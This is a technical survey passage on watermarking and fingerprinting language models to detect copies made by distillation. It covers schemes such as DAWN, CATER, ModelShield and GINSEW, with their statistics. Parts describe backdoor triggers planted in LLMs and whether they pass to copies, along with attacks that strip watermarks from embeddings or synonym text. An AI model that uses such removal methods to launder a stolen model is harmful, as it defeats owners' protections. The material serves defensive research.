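CosWM's wave can still reach a copy indirectly when a service returns only a label, if the service draws that label at random according to its probabilities. Suppose a service returns a film review's sentiment as a single word, and the wave has raised the probability of "negative" from 0.60 to 0.65. If the service always returns the more probable class, it returns "negative" either way and the wave is lost. If it draws the class at random, it returns "negative" for 65 rather than 60 of every 100 such reviews, so the wave remains in the frequencies. Zhao and colleagues used random draws in their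 text classifiers, and copies trained on the drawn labels also carried the signal.

Drawing labels at random makes a classifier less accurate. If a two-class classifier is 90 per cent sure of an answer and its confidence is accurate, its top class is right 90 per cent of the time, but a drawn class is right only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of the time. In the sentiment test, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 88.4 per cent when the service drew its labels, with the wave in half of them. Text generators commonly draw their tokens at random anyway, so an owner can use the indirect route without this extra loss. The route works less well as the temperature falls, and near zero the generator behaves like the service that always returns its top class.

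The owner also needs samples when testing a suspected copy. About 100 usable answers were enough for Charette and colleagues to find the wave in a copy of one classifier, because each answer came with a probability. A token shows only whether it belongs to some favoured group. The following calculation shows how this affects the amount of text required.

Suppose a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured. An innocent model picks favoured tokens half the time, while the copy picks them with probability $p$. If $X$ of $n$ independent tokens are favoured, the usual test statistic is

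$$z = \frac{X - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

which measures how far the count lies above the innocent average, in standard deviations. A $z$ of 3.09 or more happens to an innocent model about once in a thousand tests. For the copy, the expected value is

$$E[z] = 2\,(p - 0.5)\sqrt{n}$$

If $p$ is 0.51, this equals $0.02\sqrt{n}$, and reaching 3.09 takes $(3.09/0.02)^2$, or about 24,000 tokens. If $p$ is 0.55, about 950 tokens are enough. The number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so detecting a copy that inherits half the bias takes four times as much text.

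An expected $z$ of 3.09 gives the owner only an even chance of passing the threshold. To pass it 95 per cent of the time, the owner needs about 56,000 tokens for the smaller shift and 2,200 for the larger. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is also much looser than DAWN's standard, which limited the probability of a false accusation to $2^{-64}$. To meet that standard on average, the owner needs a $z$ of about 9.1, which requires about 206,000 tokens at $p = 0.51$.

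These are large numbers compared with 100 classifier outputs, but that much text is practical to collect. At 500 tokens per answer, 24,000 tokens come to 48 answers and 206,000 to about 410. It is harder to make the observations independent. If a model uses the same phrase in thirty answers, that is only one observation, and counting it thirty times makes the model look stolen when it wasn't. An owner who discards repeats has to collect more text than the formula calls for.

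Reading samples instead of probabilities has also weakened the signal in practice. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues added a wave-shaped signal to a translation model's word choices. The signal in a copy of the model scored about 18 when they read it from the copy's probabilities and 8.35 when they read it from the text alone. A score above 5 counted as a detection.

### Inputs without pixels

CosWM computes its wave from a picture's pixel values, and tokens have no comparable values. A program gives each token a number, but the numbers are arbitrary ("cat" might be 2,368 and "dog" 951), so arithmetic on them is meaningless.

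Zhao and colleagues used an easy fix, giving every token in the vocabulary its own list of random numbers and computing the projection from that list. This works as long as many different tokens are involved. When they put the wave into a program that labels parts of speech, it was strongest for singular proper nouns, which make up 14 per cent of all tokens and include many different names. It was ineffective for determiners, because there are only a few of them, such as "the" and "a". Each word gives one point along the projection, and two or three points are too few to trace a wave.

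Entangled triggers are harder to carry over to text. Jia and colleagues used pixel gradients to place them, then adjusted every pixel by a tiny amount. Their method also suits sound, which is continuous too. For spoken words, one of their triggers overwrote an eighth of a second of the recording with a sine wave. But words are discrete, so nobody can shift one slightly towards another and still have a word.

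An owner can still compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The gradient roughly estimates which replacements would help, but the owner has to test the promising ones because the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and replacing a token makes a large one. A 20-token prompt and a 32,000-token vocabulary allow about 640,000 single replacements, so the search is possible but slower than adjusting pixels. The adjustment was optional in the original method anyway.

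Entanglement may also be harder in language models for reasons unrelated to discrete inputs. The method pulls the triggers towards ordinary examples of a target class. A text generator has no target class in that sense, so the owner would have to decide which ordinary prompts a trigger should resemble. Most language models have residual connections throughout, which Jia and colleagues blamed for the difficulty of entangling triggers in deep image classifiers. They also found entanglement harder with 100 classes than with ten, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. They did not test text generators, so these are only reasons to expect difficulty.

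### Answers that anyone can check

To give a wrong answer from a ten-class image classifier, DAWN picks one of the nine incorrect classes. A text generator has no such list. The owner could shuffle the highest probabilities at some token, as DAWN does with classes, but that may turn the sentence into nonsense. The owner could instead prepare a fluent but false reply.

DAWN's assumption that the thief accepts whatever the interface returns is less plausible when the false replies are text. A thief copying a language model very likely has access to another one and can use it to grade each answer before training. That model would flag a reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Developers filter training text this way to improve its quality, so a thief might discard the planted answers without suspecting a watermark.

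Of the differences in this section, this one comes closest to a real barrier for a classifier scheme. The thief's other model could miss false answers to questions that are too hard for it, but honest customers rely most on the source model for those same questions and are least able to spot its mistakes.

The owner could instead plant replies that are unusual but true, such as an odd comparison in an otherwise correct explanation. These are harder to notice than planted labels, because customers expect a chatbot's answers to the same question to vary. Comparing the source model with another model doesn't help the thief much either, because even two models without watermarks seldom answer in the same words.

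An unusual reply is also strong evidence when it appears in a suspect model's output. With ten classes, DAWN needs dozens of triggers to keep the chance of a false accusation below $2^{-64}$. Suppose a planted reply is 20 tokens long, and an unrelated model would pick each token with probability 0.1. That model would produce the whole reply with probability $10^{-20}$, so a single match meets the same standard. The 0.1 is only an example. An owner would have to measure the real figure on other models, because stock phrases are far more likely than the vocabulary's size suggests.

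A longer reply is also harder for the copy to reproduce exactly. If the copy picks each token of a 20-token reply correctly with probability 0.9, it produces the whole reply only about 12 per cent of the time. The owner would have to query it repeatedly or accept partial matches.

The larger difficulty is getting the copy to learn the reply at all. A reply that the source model gives only to a secret prompt has the same problem as plain trigger images. If the owner places such replies among the answers to ordinary queries, the copy has to memorise each one from a single example, which takes repeated passes over the data. Szyller and colleagues needed about 100 passes to train an accurate digit classifier on answers that included DAWN's false ones, compared with 10 for the same network without them. Developers often fine-tune large language models for only a few passes, so a planted reply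 might fail to reach the copy simply because training was short. Szyller and colleagues worked only with images, so their results can't show whether such a failure would come from short training or from the change to text output.

### How much choice a sentence leaves

A mark that customers won't notice can only use choices among acceptable words. CosWM's formula ignores this restriction, and it is easy to work out what would happen if an owner applied it unchanged to a text generator, with one token as the target class. At each step the formula adds a total of $2\varepsilon$ to the probabilities before rescaling them. Part of this goes to the target token, and the rest is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. The share of tokens that come from the wave instead of the language model is

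$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a mild setting for a classifier, about one token in eleven would be either the target token or a word picked at random from the vocabulary. A classifier tolerates the same change because it normally reports its top class, which rarely changes when implausible classes gain a little probability. Retraining with the wave in place, as Charette and colleagues did, would not help with text, because the formula adds the same amount whatever the model has learned.

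So the mark has to favour words that the model already considers likely. Even then the room varies from one point in the text to the next. Entropy measures it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and 4 bits when 16 tokens are equally likely.

Three invented cases show how much this matters. In each, the key favours half of the candidate tokens, and the mark multiplies their probabilities by 1.5 before rescaling. In the first case, a factual answer, the model completes "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The mark raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.993 if the key favours it, or that of the alternative to 0.015 if the key favours that instead. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of picking a favoured token is 50.4 per cent, barely above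 the 50 per cent expected from an innocent model.

In the second case, the model writes a story in which 16 words are equally likely to come next, and eight of them are favoured. The watermark raises the favoured share from 50 to 60 per cent. In the third case, the model writes a computer program. Nine tokens in ten are forced because they close a bracket or repeat a variable's name, and the tenth is as free as a word in the story. The favoured share therefore averages 51 per cent, the weaker case in the earlier calculation.

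| Text | Average entropy per token | Favoured share with the mark | Tokens for an expected $z$ of 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 0.08 bits | 50.4% | about 141,000 |
| Program | 0.4 bits | 51% | about 24,000 |
| Story | 4 bits | 60% | about 240 |

The same mark thus needs nearly 600 times as much text in the first case as in the last. An owner can reduce the amount of text needed by counting only the tokens at positions where more than one token was plausible. In the program, 240 such tokens would be enough, and about 2,400 tokens of code would contain them. The owner needs a way to identify these tokens, such as running the source model on the same text.

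Low-entropy text is harder to watermark, and if an answer has only one acceptable wording, no mark in the wording is possible. DAWN doesn't have this limit because it can return a false label for any input, however certain the classifier is.

Watermarks that replace words in finished text, instead of changing the model's probabilities, face a similar restriction. He et al. wanted to swap common words for synonyms but found that nouns and verbs have too many forms to replace cleanly. They used only adjectives, so most words in a sentence could not carry the watermark.

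The available results don't show that marks are strongest in the freest kinds of writing, as one would expect from this. Zhao and colleagues tested their 2023 scheme on two models, using the same method of choosing words for both. Copies of the translation model had a signal of 18.3 and copies of the model that writes story endings had 11.4, although translation allows less freedom than storytelling. But the models differed in other ways, including their training data and vocabulary size (7,000 tokens for translation and 25,000 for stories), so the comparison is weak evidence about entropy either way. A fair test would put one mark into one model and vary only how constrained the prompts are.

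### Contexts that seldom recur

In a text generator, unlike a classifier, each output affects the ones that follow. An owner who wants to watermark the text has to decide how much of the preceding text the watermarking rule should use.

A watermarking rule that ignores the preceding text always favours the same words. A copy can learn this preference easily because it appears thousands of times in the training text, but the thief might notice that those words are unusually common. A rule that favours different words depending on the preceding text is better hidden but harder for the copy to learn.

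The more preceding tokens a watermark rule depends on, the fewer examples of each context the thief's data contains. If each of the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 contained 500 tokens of answer, the total would be about 8 billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a rule that depends on one preceding token involves 32,000 contexts, with an average of 250,000 examples each. A rule that depends on two involves about a billion contexts, with an average of eight examples each. With three, there are 33 trillion contexts, and most of them never occur. Real text is distributed much less evenly, so a copy would still see common phrases often, but it could learn the rule only for those.

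Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared their word replacements with an older machine translation watermark by Venugopal and colleagues, which computes secret bits from the text. They tried computing the bits from single words, word pairs, word triples and whole sentences. The table shows how often copied models produced the marked value, where chance would give about 0.5.

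| Bits taken from | Translation | News summaries | Image captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Pairs of words | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Triples of words | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Whole sentences | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The mark based on single words was statistically detectable in all three tasks, the one based on pairs in two, and those based on triples and sentences in none. Context length may explain this directly, or the longer-context marks may have changed the text less to begin with, leaving the copies less to learn. The second explanation is consistent with the drop in translation quality on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, which was 0.7 points with the single-word mark and only 0.1 with the sentence mark.

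DAWN's rule is at the extreme end of this range because it depends on the entire input. Each planted answer is therefore an exception with no pattern behind it, and a classifier with spare capacity can memorise a hundred of them. But a watermark in the wording of text has to be a general pattern for the owner to detect it in answers to new prompts, and a copy can learn such a pattern only from contexts that it sees repeatedly in training.

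### A copy that could already write

Someone copying a language model will usually start with another model that already writes well and train it on the source model's answers to a limited range of prompts, perhaps only programming questions. People who steal classifiers do something similar when they use transfer learning, which removed many of the watermarks that Lukas and colleagues tested.

The difference is in what the thief still has to learn. An image network borrowed for a new task needs a new output layer, since it has no opinion about traffic signs until someone trains it on them. A pretrained language model already gives a probability to every token in every context. In the usual training rule, the average push on a token's score is proportional to

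$$p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{copy}}$$

so the copy moves only where the two models disagree. If the source model's mark raises a group of words from 0.50 to 0.51, and the pretrained model has them at 0.50, the push is 0.01. It points in the right direction, but it is weak beside the pushes that teach the copy new facts or a new style. A thief who stops early might get most of the useful knowledge and little of the mark.

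A copy that starts from a pretrained model can still pick up the mark, at least when the thief trains it thoroughly on the same task that the owner later tests. Zhao and colleagues included copies that started from BART and mBART, two pretrained language models, and their test ranked all of them above unmarked models in both translation and story writing. The signal also grew with the number of passes over the data. However, these were small models, each trained for a single task. In earlier work on text classifiers, the same researchers warn that their mark may fail if the thief makes only a few queries and trains on a handful of examples, which is more practical when the starting model is already good.

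A narrow set of prompts can also make the mark harder to detect, because the copy learns it in contexts that resemble the thief's prompts, and the owner may not know what those were. Stored queries would help here, as they do with CosWM, since an owner who finds a suspicious account full of programming questions can test the suspected model with programming questions. Without stored queries, the owner may test the model on topics where it never learned the mark, which lowers the average shift. If only a tenth of the test text comes from the right topic, the shift is a tenth as large and the owner needs a hundred times as many tokens.

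### Text in, a class out

Text classification helps separate these differences because the input is language but the output is still a choice from a short list. If language itself made the classifier watermarks fail, they should also fail on text classifiers.

Both the cosine signal and the class-feature watermark of Xiao and colleagues carried over to text. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues tested the cosine signal on film reviews, pairs of news sentences, part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition. Every copy of a marked model had a signal of at least 16, whether the thief trained on probabilities or sampled labels, and no other model reached 5. The method needed a new projection to handle discrete input, but few other changes.

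The two labelling tasks are closer to text generation than image classification is. The model labels every word, so its output is a sequence, and for parts of speech it chooses among 47 labels. Unlike a text generator, though, it doesn't read its earlier labels before choosing the next one, and each word normally has only one correct label. A text generator also has a much larger vocabulary, with thousands of tokens.

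This suggests that the output is the source of the problem, but the control is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues changed the scheme as well as the data. They replaced the projection, marked only half of the answers, and left out the retraining that CosWM requires. Their word-labelling models also differ from a text generator in at least three ways: the number of possible outputs, whether each output affects the next, and whether many answers are acceptable. Researchers could test one change at a time with a model that writes text from a vocabulary of 50 words, or one that labels words using its earlier labels as input. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor He and colleagues ran such a test.

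## Trigger inputs and word substitution in language models

The trigger set was the easiest classifier watermark to move to language models. An owner can train a model to answer a secret prompt with a fixed reply. Researchers call this fingerprinting, and *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to the backdoors that Adi, Zhang and their colleagues put into image classifiers in 2018.

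### Secret prompts in released models

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, designed a fingerprint to help publishers who release a model's weights under a licence recognise the model after someone has fine-tuned it and presented it as their own. The publisher trains the model to answer secret prompts with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Each prompt is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training set has ten of these prompts, plus 50 ordinary instructions that keep the model from collapsing into nonsense. Fingerprinting a model with 13 billion parameters takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

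Older fingerprints used short nonsense triggers such as "cf", which text generators had trouble learning and fine-tuning easily erased. The researchers report that every fingerprint using the longer prompts worked before release and that fine-tuning erased none. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several successors, including one that chooses its fingerprints cryptographically and one that hides the ownership message in a normal-looking reply.

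A fingerprint can help show that someone fine-tuned a suspect model from the publisher's weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* explicitly treats detecting a model trained on answers from an interface as a different problem.

### Copies that never see the trigger

Someone copying a model through its interface has no reason to send it a jumble of Pokémon names, so the answers they record never include "hedgehog" as a reply to such a prompt. Plain triggers in image classifiers often failed to transfer to copies for the same reason.

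Recent experiments with planted refusals suggest that the same is true of language models. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request containing a secret trigger. These source models refused at least 98.5 per cent of triggered requests. The researchers then trained copies on answers to 3,000 ordinary questions without triggers. Copies trained on the written answers refused an average of 1.31 per cent of triggered requests, slightly less than models never exposed to the backdoor (2.19 per cent).

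The backdoor did transfer when the copies trained on token probabilities instead of text. These copies refused 31.03 per cent of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5 per cent. But their training used the source model's scores for 1,000 tokens at every step, far more than a thief ordinarily receives. Even these copies never reproduced the planted refusal sentence exactly, so an ownership test that requires an exact match would have missed all of them.

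Written answers did pass on other changes. When Mansurov and colleagues instead fine-tuned the source models on questions from a science test, copies trained on ordinary written answers gained an average of 4.81 points on that test. They suggest that this kind of training shifts a model's answers broadly, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. They ran most of their experiments only once, but they report that De Muri and colleagues also found in 2025 that standard triggers largely fail to pass through text. A trigger that De Muri and colleagues designed to survive distillation did pass.

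The outcome changes if the trigger appears in the prompts used to train the copy. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger into 150 of 3,000 training prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, small Qwen copies trained on the source model's text refused 62 per cent of triggered requests. Llama and Gemma models trained without any source model learned the same backdoor from the 150 planted examples and refused 87 to 93 per cent. A model's owner can't plant a trigger this way, because the thief writes the training prompts.

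The same experiments show why an ownership test needs control prompts. When the trigger's position varied, the Qwen copies refused 16 per cent of requests containing the trigger and 19 per cent of those containing other two-letter strings. Anyone who tried only the real trigger might have concluded that the backdoor had partly survived.

### Trigger words in embedding services

An embedding service takes a text and returns a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Customers use these vectors to classify or recommend texts. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) describes EmbMarker, a watermark for such services that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2023.

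The owner chooses a set of moderately common words as triggers and a secret target vector $w$. If the model's normal vector for a text is $e$, the service returns

$$e' = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\,w}{\lVert (1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\,w \rVert}$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the number of trigger words in the text, up to a limit. The division gives every returned vector a length of 1. In two dimensions, suppose $e = (1, 0)$, $w = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. The service then returns about $(0.95, 0.32)$, so the vector's cosine similarity to the target has risen from 0 to 0.32.

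To test a suspect service, the owner sends it some texts made only of trigger words and some without any. If the service is a copy, the texts with trigger words should lie closer to $w$ than the others.

A model that returns a vector gives its owner several advantages that are lost when a model returns text. The owner can shift an answer slightly without making it wrong, as with a classifier's soft labels, and the thief trains directly on the shifted numbers. The triggers are ordinary words that also occur in the thief's queries, so the copy can learn one general rule from many examples instead of memorising exceptions. The owner can then measure the shift directly instead of estimating it from many sampled words.

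Shetty and colleagues built an attack to remove the watermark from the vectors. It compares the service's vectors with those of an unrelated model and picks out pairs of texts whose similarity differs suspiciously between the two. All the marked vectors are shifted towards the same target, so the main directions that the suspicious vectors share reveal it. The thief removes those directions and trains on what is left. The attack recovered the target almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

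The table shows how much closer the texts with trigger words were to the target than the other texts were, in hundredths of cosine similarity. It also gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers built on the vectors.

| Data | Gap without mark | Gap with mark | Gap after attack | Accuracy with mark / after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | −0.18 | 3.56 | 0.99 | 93.12 / 90.46 |
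| News (MIND) | −0.69 | 4.69 | 0.55 | 77.19 / 75.51 |
| News (AG News) | 0.56 | 12.76 | 0.27 | 93.52 / 92.87 |
| Emails (Enron) | −0.38 | 5.93 | 0.59 | 94.61 / 95.56 |

The attack left little of the mark, and the vectors remained useful.

Shetty and colleagues propose a fix called WARDEN, which uses several target vectors, each with its own group of trigger words. The owner claims that a model is a copy if the test succeeds for any of the target vectors. On the film reviews, detection after the attack generally improved as the number of target vectors grew, although the attack still recovered each of ten target vectors with a similarity of about 0.95 or more.

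More targets also give an innocent model more chances to be wrongly flagged. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 per cent false positive rate, an innocent model will fail at least one about 40 per cent of the time. Shetty and colleagues saw misleadingly low p-values in unmarked models when they used many targets, and they advise owners to look at the size of the gap as well. Owners could also require a p-value below 0.005 for each of the ten tests, which keeps the overall false positive rate below 5 per cent.

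### Swapping adjectives for synonyms

A lexical watermark for services that return text, proposed by He and colleagues in 2021, replaces whole words after the model has written its answer.

The owner ranks the adjectives in the training data by frequency. Starting with the most common, the owner looks up each one in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and takes the last $M$ synonyms listed, to find rarely used substitutes. The owner discards adjectives with fewer than $M$ synonyms.

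A secret hash function then turns each group of $M + 1$ words into a whole number $I$, and the remainder

$$i = I \bmod (M+1)$$

picks one word from the group. Suppose the group is "great" and "outstanding", numbered 0 and 1, and the hash gives 7. The remainder after dividing by 2 is 1, so the service writes "outstanding" wherever the model wrote "great". The choice never changes with the sentence. If the remainder had been 0, "great" would have stayed. A variant of the scheme uses the hash to choose between British and American spellings.

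To test a suspect model, the owner collects its answers to a set of prompts and counts every word that belongs to one of the groups. If there are $n$ such words and $k$ of them are the owner's choices, the hit rate is $k/n$. The null hypothesis is that an innocent model hits the owner's choice with probability $1/(M+1)$ each time. With $X$ following that binomial distribution, the p-value is

$$2 \min\big(P(X \ge k),\, P(X \le k)\big)$$

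For 35 hits among 50 words, the p-value is about 0.007 with one substitute per adjective and about 0.0000003 with two, because a random choice among three words hits less often than a choice between two. This helps explain why He and colleagues got smaller p-values with larger groups.

They tested the mark on German-to-English translation, news summaries and image captions, with 200 examples for each. The source models and the copies were small networks, each trained for one task. The table gives results for the copies, with two substitutes per adjective in the synonym version. The quality scores measure agreement with human-written text and use a different scale for each task.

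| Task | Hit rate, synonyms | p-value, synonyms | p-value, spelling | Quality: no mark / synonyms / spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.92 | below $10^{-8}$ | below $10^{-4}$ | 30.3 / 30.1 / 29.8 |
| News summaries | 0.91 | below $10^{-12}$ | below $10^{-4}$ | 35.0 / 34.6 / 34.8 |
| Image captions | 1.00 | below $10^{-14}$ | below $10^{-3}$ | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.5 |

The spelling mark had a hit rate of 1.00 in every task. Its p-values are weaker, presumably because few English words have two spellings, so there were fewer words to count.

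The synonym mark also remained detectable when the copies were trained in other ways. When the thief queried the translation model with sentences from talks or legal texts, the copies' hit rates were 0.89 and 0.90. Copies that started from the pretrained models BART and mBART also acquired the mark, with p-values below $10^{-9}$. The owner could still detect it when only 10 per cent of the copy's training translations came from the source model and people had written the rest.

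Word substitution makes text worse for readers than the quality scores indicate. In one example from He and colleagues, a copied model's news summary contains "a outstanding deal of individual variability", because the rule replaces "great" with "outstanding" even in the fixed phrase "a great deal of".

Before relying on the test, an owner also needs to check its null hypothesis, that an innocent model matches the owner's choices half the time. The hash makes one choice per group of words rather than one per occurrence, so a common word can skew the result. Suppose "new" accounts for half of all the counted words and the hash keeps it. If the other groups split evenly, an innocent model's hit rate is then 75 per cent instead of 50. He and colleagues found p-values above 0.1 for unmarked models in all three tasks, so their lists seem to have been balanced.

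### What word counts give away

A thief can find the substituted words without knowing the secret hash by comparing word counts in marked and ordinary translations. Suppose ordinary translations of some documents contain "great" 500 times and "outstanding" 20 times, while the marked translations contain "great" 0 times and "outstanding" 520 times. Both words will stand out immediately. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for the 2021 scheme and found that the replaced words had the largest falls in frequency and their substitutes the largest rises.

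The thief can then change the words back. For the spelling version, converting everything to American spelling is enough.

Even a thief who doesn't know the owner's choices can weaken the mark by picking synonyms at random before training. If each group has two words, and the thief picks again at random for a share $r$ of their occurrences, a hit rate of $h$ in the training text becomes

$$(1-r)\,h + \frac{r}{2}$$

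With $h = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the hit rate falls to 0.75. With $r = 1$, it falls to 0.5, the same as for an innocent model. Swapping synonyms also makes the thief's text worse, because synonyms are rarely interchangeable in every context. Pang, Qi and colleagues (2024) say in *ModelShield* that edits are a particular problem for fixed synonym rules, but their editing experiments test a different watermark.

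### Making the choice depend on the context

CATER, the successor that He and colleagues proposed in 2022, still swaps synonyms but chooses each one based on the grammar around the word. In the simplest version, the choice depends on the part of speech of the preceding word. The owner chooses a rule that changes the wording within each context as much as possible while leaving each word's overall frequency almost unchanged.

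Let $P(w \mid c)$ be the normal probability of word $w$ in context $c$, and $\hat P(w \mid c)$ its probability under the rule, which is always 0 or 1. For each group of synonyms, the owner minimises

$$\Big\lVert \sum_c \hat P(\cdot \mid c)P(c) - \sum_c P(\cdot \mid c)P(c) \Big\rVert^2 - \frac{\alpha}{|C|} \sum_c \big\lVert \hat P(\cdot \mid c) - P(\cdot \mid c) \big\rVert^2$$

where $|C|$ is the number of contexts. The first term penalises changes in overall frequency. The second rewards changes within each context, with a small weight $\alpha$ of 0.01.

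Suppose "area" and "region" together occur 1,000 times, 600 times after a determiner such as "the" and 400 times after an adjective. In normal text, "area" makes up 60 per cent of the uses in each context, or 600 in all. There are four possible rules.

| After a determiner | After an adjective | Total uses of "area" | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| area | region | 600 | −0.005 |
| region | area | 400 | 0.075 |
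| area | area | 1,000 | 0.317 |
| region | region | 0 | 0.713 |

The owner picks the rule in the first row. The service now writes "area" after a determiner ("the area") and "region" after an adjective ("a coastal region"). Each word appears exactly as often as before, so counting words does not expose the rule. An innocent model would follow this rule in 360 of the 600 uses after a determiner and 160 of the 400 after an adjective, or 52 per cent overall. If a copy follows it in 70 per cent of 200 uses, its rate is about five standard deviations above the innocent rate.

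A thief who knows the method can sort the uses by context and look for contexts in which only one of the two words ever appears. CATER counters this with higher-order conditions, which combine the parts of speech of several neighbouring words. With 36 parts of speech there are 36 contexts of the first order, 1,296 of the second and 46,656 of the third. Most third-order contexts then occur only a few times in the thief's data, and a rare context often looks one-sided by chance. If an unmarked pair has normal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, three uses in the same context will all be the same word with probability

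$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$$

A synonym group used only once always looks one-sided, because only one of its words appears. The thief doesn't know which groups carry a rule, so they have trouble telling those groups from the much larger number that look one-sided by chance.

He and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the thief has collected $N$ uses of the synonyms and there are $|F|^K$ contexts of order $K$, at least

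$$|F|^K - \frac{N}{m+1}$$

contexts have $m$ uses or fewer. For 10,000 uses, third-order contexts and $m = 3$, that is 44,156 contexts. But 10,000 uses can't fill more than 10,000 contexts, so at least 36,656 of these never appear in the data and the thief has no need to examine them. The researchers' count on real training data is better evidence, and it also found far more suspicious contexts than actual rules. Even so, a thief could concentrate on common contexts, where an unmarked pair is much less likely to look one-sided by accident.

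A hidden rule is harder for a copy to learn. First-order CATER gave p-values below $10^{-7}$ for both translation and summaries, compared with $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$ for fixed synonyms in the same tests, and the evidence weakened as the order rose. More than half of the copy's training data had to be watermarked, whereas the 2021 scheme needed only a tenth. Quality fell slightly, with the translation score dropping from 31.1 to 30.8.

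An existing filter that deletes unlikely words did not remove the mark. It raised the p-value for translation from below $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-5}$, but it lowered the translation score to 27.0. He et al. argue that a thief who rewrote every possible synonym would also ruin the copy, though they don't measure that loss.

The CATER paper also warns that owners could misuse the method to sue innocent competitors, because the gap between marked and unmarked models is small, and it advises judges to require a stricter p-value threshold, such as $10^{-6}$. When the source models were BART and mBART and the copies had various designs, all six reported p-values were above that threshold, and the highest was just below $10^{-3}$.

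### A model that marks its own answers

Synonym lists cause awkward phrases because the replacement program swaps words without accounting for the meaning of the sentence. In Pang and colleagues' test of the 2021 scheme, it turned new television seasons into "novel seasons". Their alternative, ModelShield, has the source model choose the words. The service adds a hidden instruction to each query, telling the model to include watermark words in its answer. The owner stores those words with the query and returns only the answer.

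If someone comes under suspicion, the owner retrieves their past queries and puts them to the suspect model. The score for answer $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{tokens in the stored words that reappear}}{\text{tokens in the answer}}$$

For example, if two stored words reappear in a 100-token answer and take up three tokens in total, the score is 0.03. The quick version of the test averages the scores of the highest-scoring answers (the top 100 for 4,000 queries) and checks whether the average is significantly above 0.11. Pang and colleagues set this threshold just above 0.0995, the highest average they found in human writing. A more detailed version compares the suspect model's scores with those of its base model and of a model trained on unmarked answers.

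The experiments used GPT-3.5 as the source model. The copies started from GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 and Mistral and were trained on 4,000 marked answers from each of two question collections. The quick test gave average p-values below $10^{-9}$ for all six combinations of starting model and question collection. Neither the base models nor models trained on unmarked GPT-3.5 answers triggered a false alarm in ten repetitions. Because the unmarked answers came from the same source model, the difference must come from the hidden instruction and not from ordinary imitation of GPT-3.5's style.

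The mark survived when the thief randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped words in the answers before training. If the thief trained on only 400 of the 4,000 answers, the p-value rose to about 0.01, which is weak evidence for an accusation. The models still added watermark words at least 91 per cent of the time when given simple requests to ignore the hidden instruction. Limiting answers to five tokens left less room for the watermark, and the success rate ranged from about 24 to 74 per cent, depending on the model.

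ModelShield has no fixed rule that a thief could find by counting words, but the owner has to store the chosen words for every customer's queries. DAWN had been criticized by He and colleagues for a similar burden. Pang and colleagues argue that providers already keep complete conversation logs and that a few extra words per answer add little to them. As with trigger sets, the owner would also have to commit to the stored words before any dispute.

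The test also gives the copy the same queries that the thief sent to the source model, and the copy may have been trained on them. A high score might therefore mean that the copy has memorised individual answers, as copies of DAWN-protected classifiers memorise false labels. The scores did rise with every extra pass over the training data. An owner could test for this by giving both models new questions and checking whether the copy still favours the same words as the source model.

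## The cosine signal, from class probabilities to words

A synonym rule leaves a watermark in the finished text, which a thief can look for by counting words. An owner can instead alter the probabilities from which the model picks each word, much as CosWM alters an image classifier's class probabilities. Zhao, Li and Wang's Distillation-Resistant Watermarking (2022) applies this idea to text classifiers by adding a cosine wave to their output probabilities, and their GINSEW (2023) does the same for text generators.

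### A wave that depends on one token

CosWM uses every pixel value to find a picture's position on the wave. In Distillation-Resistant Watermarking, Zhao and colleagues use a single token. They give each token in the vocabulary a secret list of random numbers, multiply it entry by entry with a second secret list $v$, and add up the results. These sums cluster around zero, which would crowd most tokens into one part of the wave, so a function $F$ spreads them evenly between 0 and 1:

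$$g(x) = F\big(v^{\top} M_{t(x)}\big)$$

Here $t(x)$ is the chosen token of input $x$, and $M_{t(x)}$ is that token's list of numbers. The wave is $\cos(f_w\, g(x))$. Zhao and colleagues used a frequency of $f_w = 16$, so the wave completes about two and a half cycles as $g(x)$ goes from 0 to 1.

The chosen token is the word itself in a model that labels every word, and the second token of the sentence in a model that classifies whole sentences. All film reviews with "film" as the second token therefore get the same shift, perhaps slightly towards "negative". A copy can learn this rule easily because common tokens appear often in the thief's data.

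The wave changes the class probabilities according to CosWM's formula, with a strength $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. A second secret projection selects about half of the tokens, and the service marks only answers that depend on them.

For two classes, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage if the service reports its most probable class and the classifier's confidence is accurate. The expected loss of accuracy is at most

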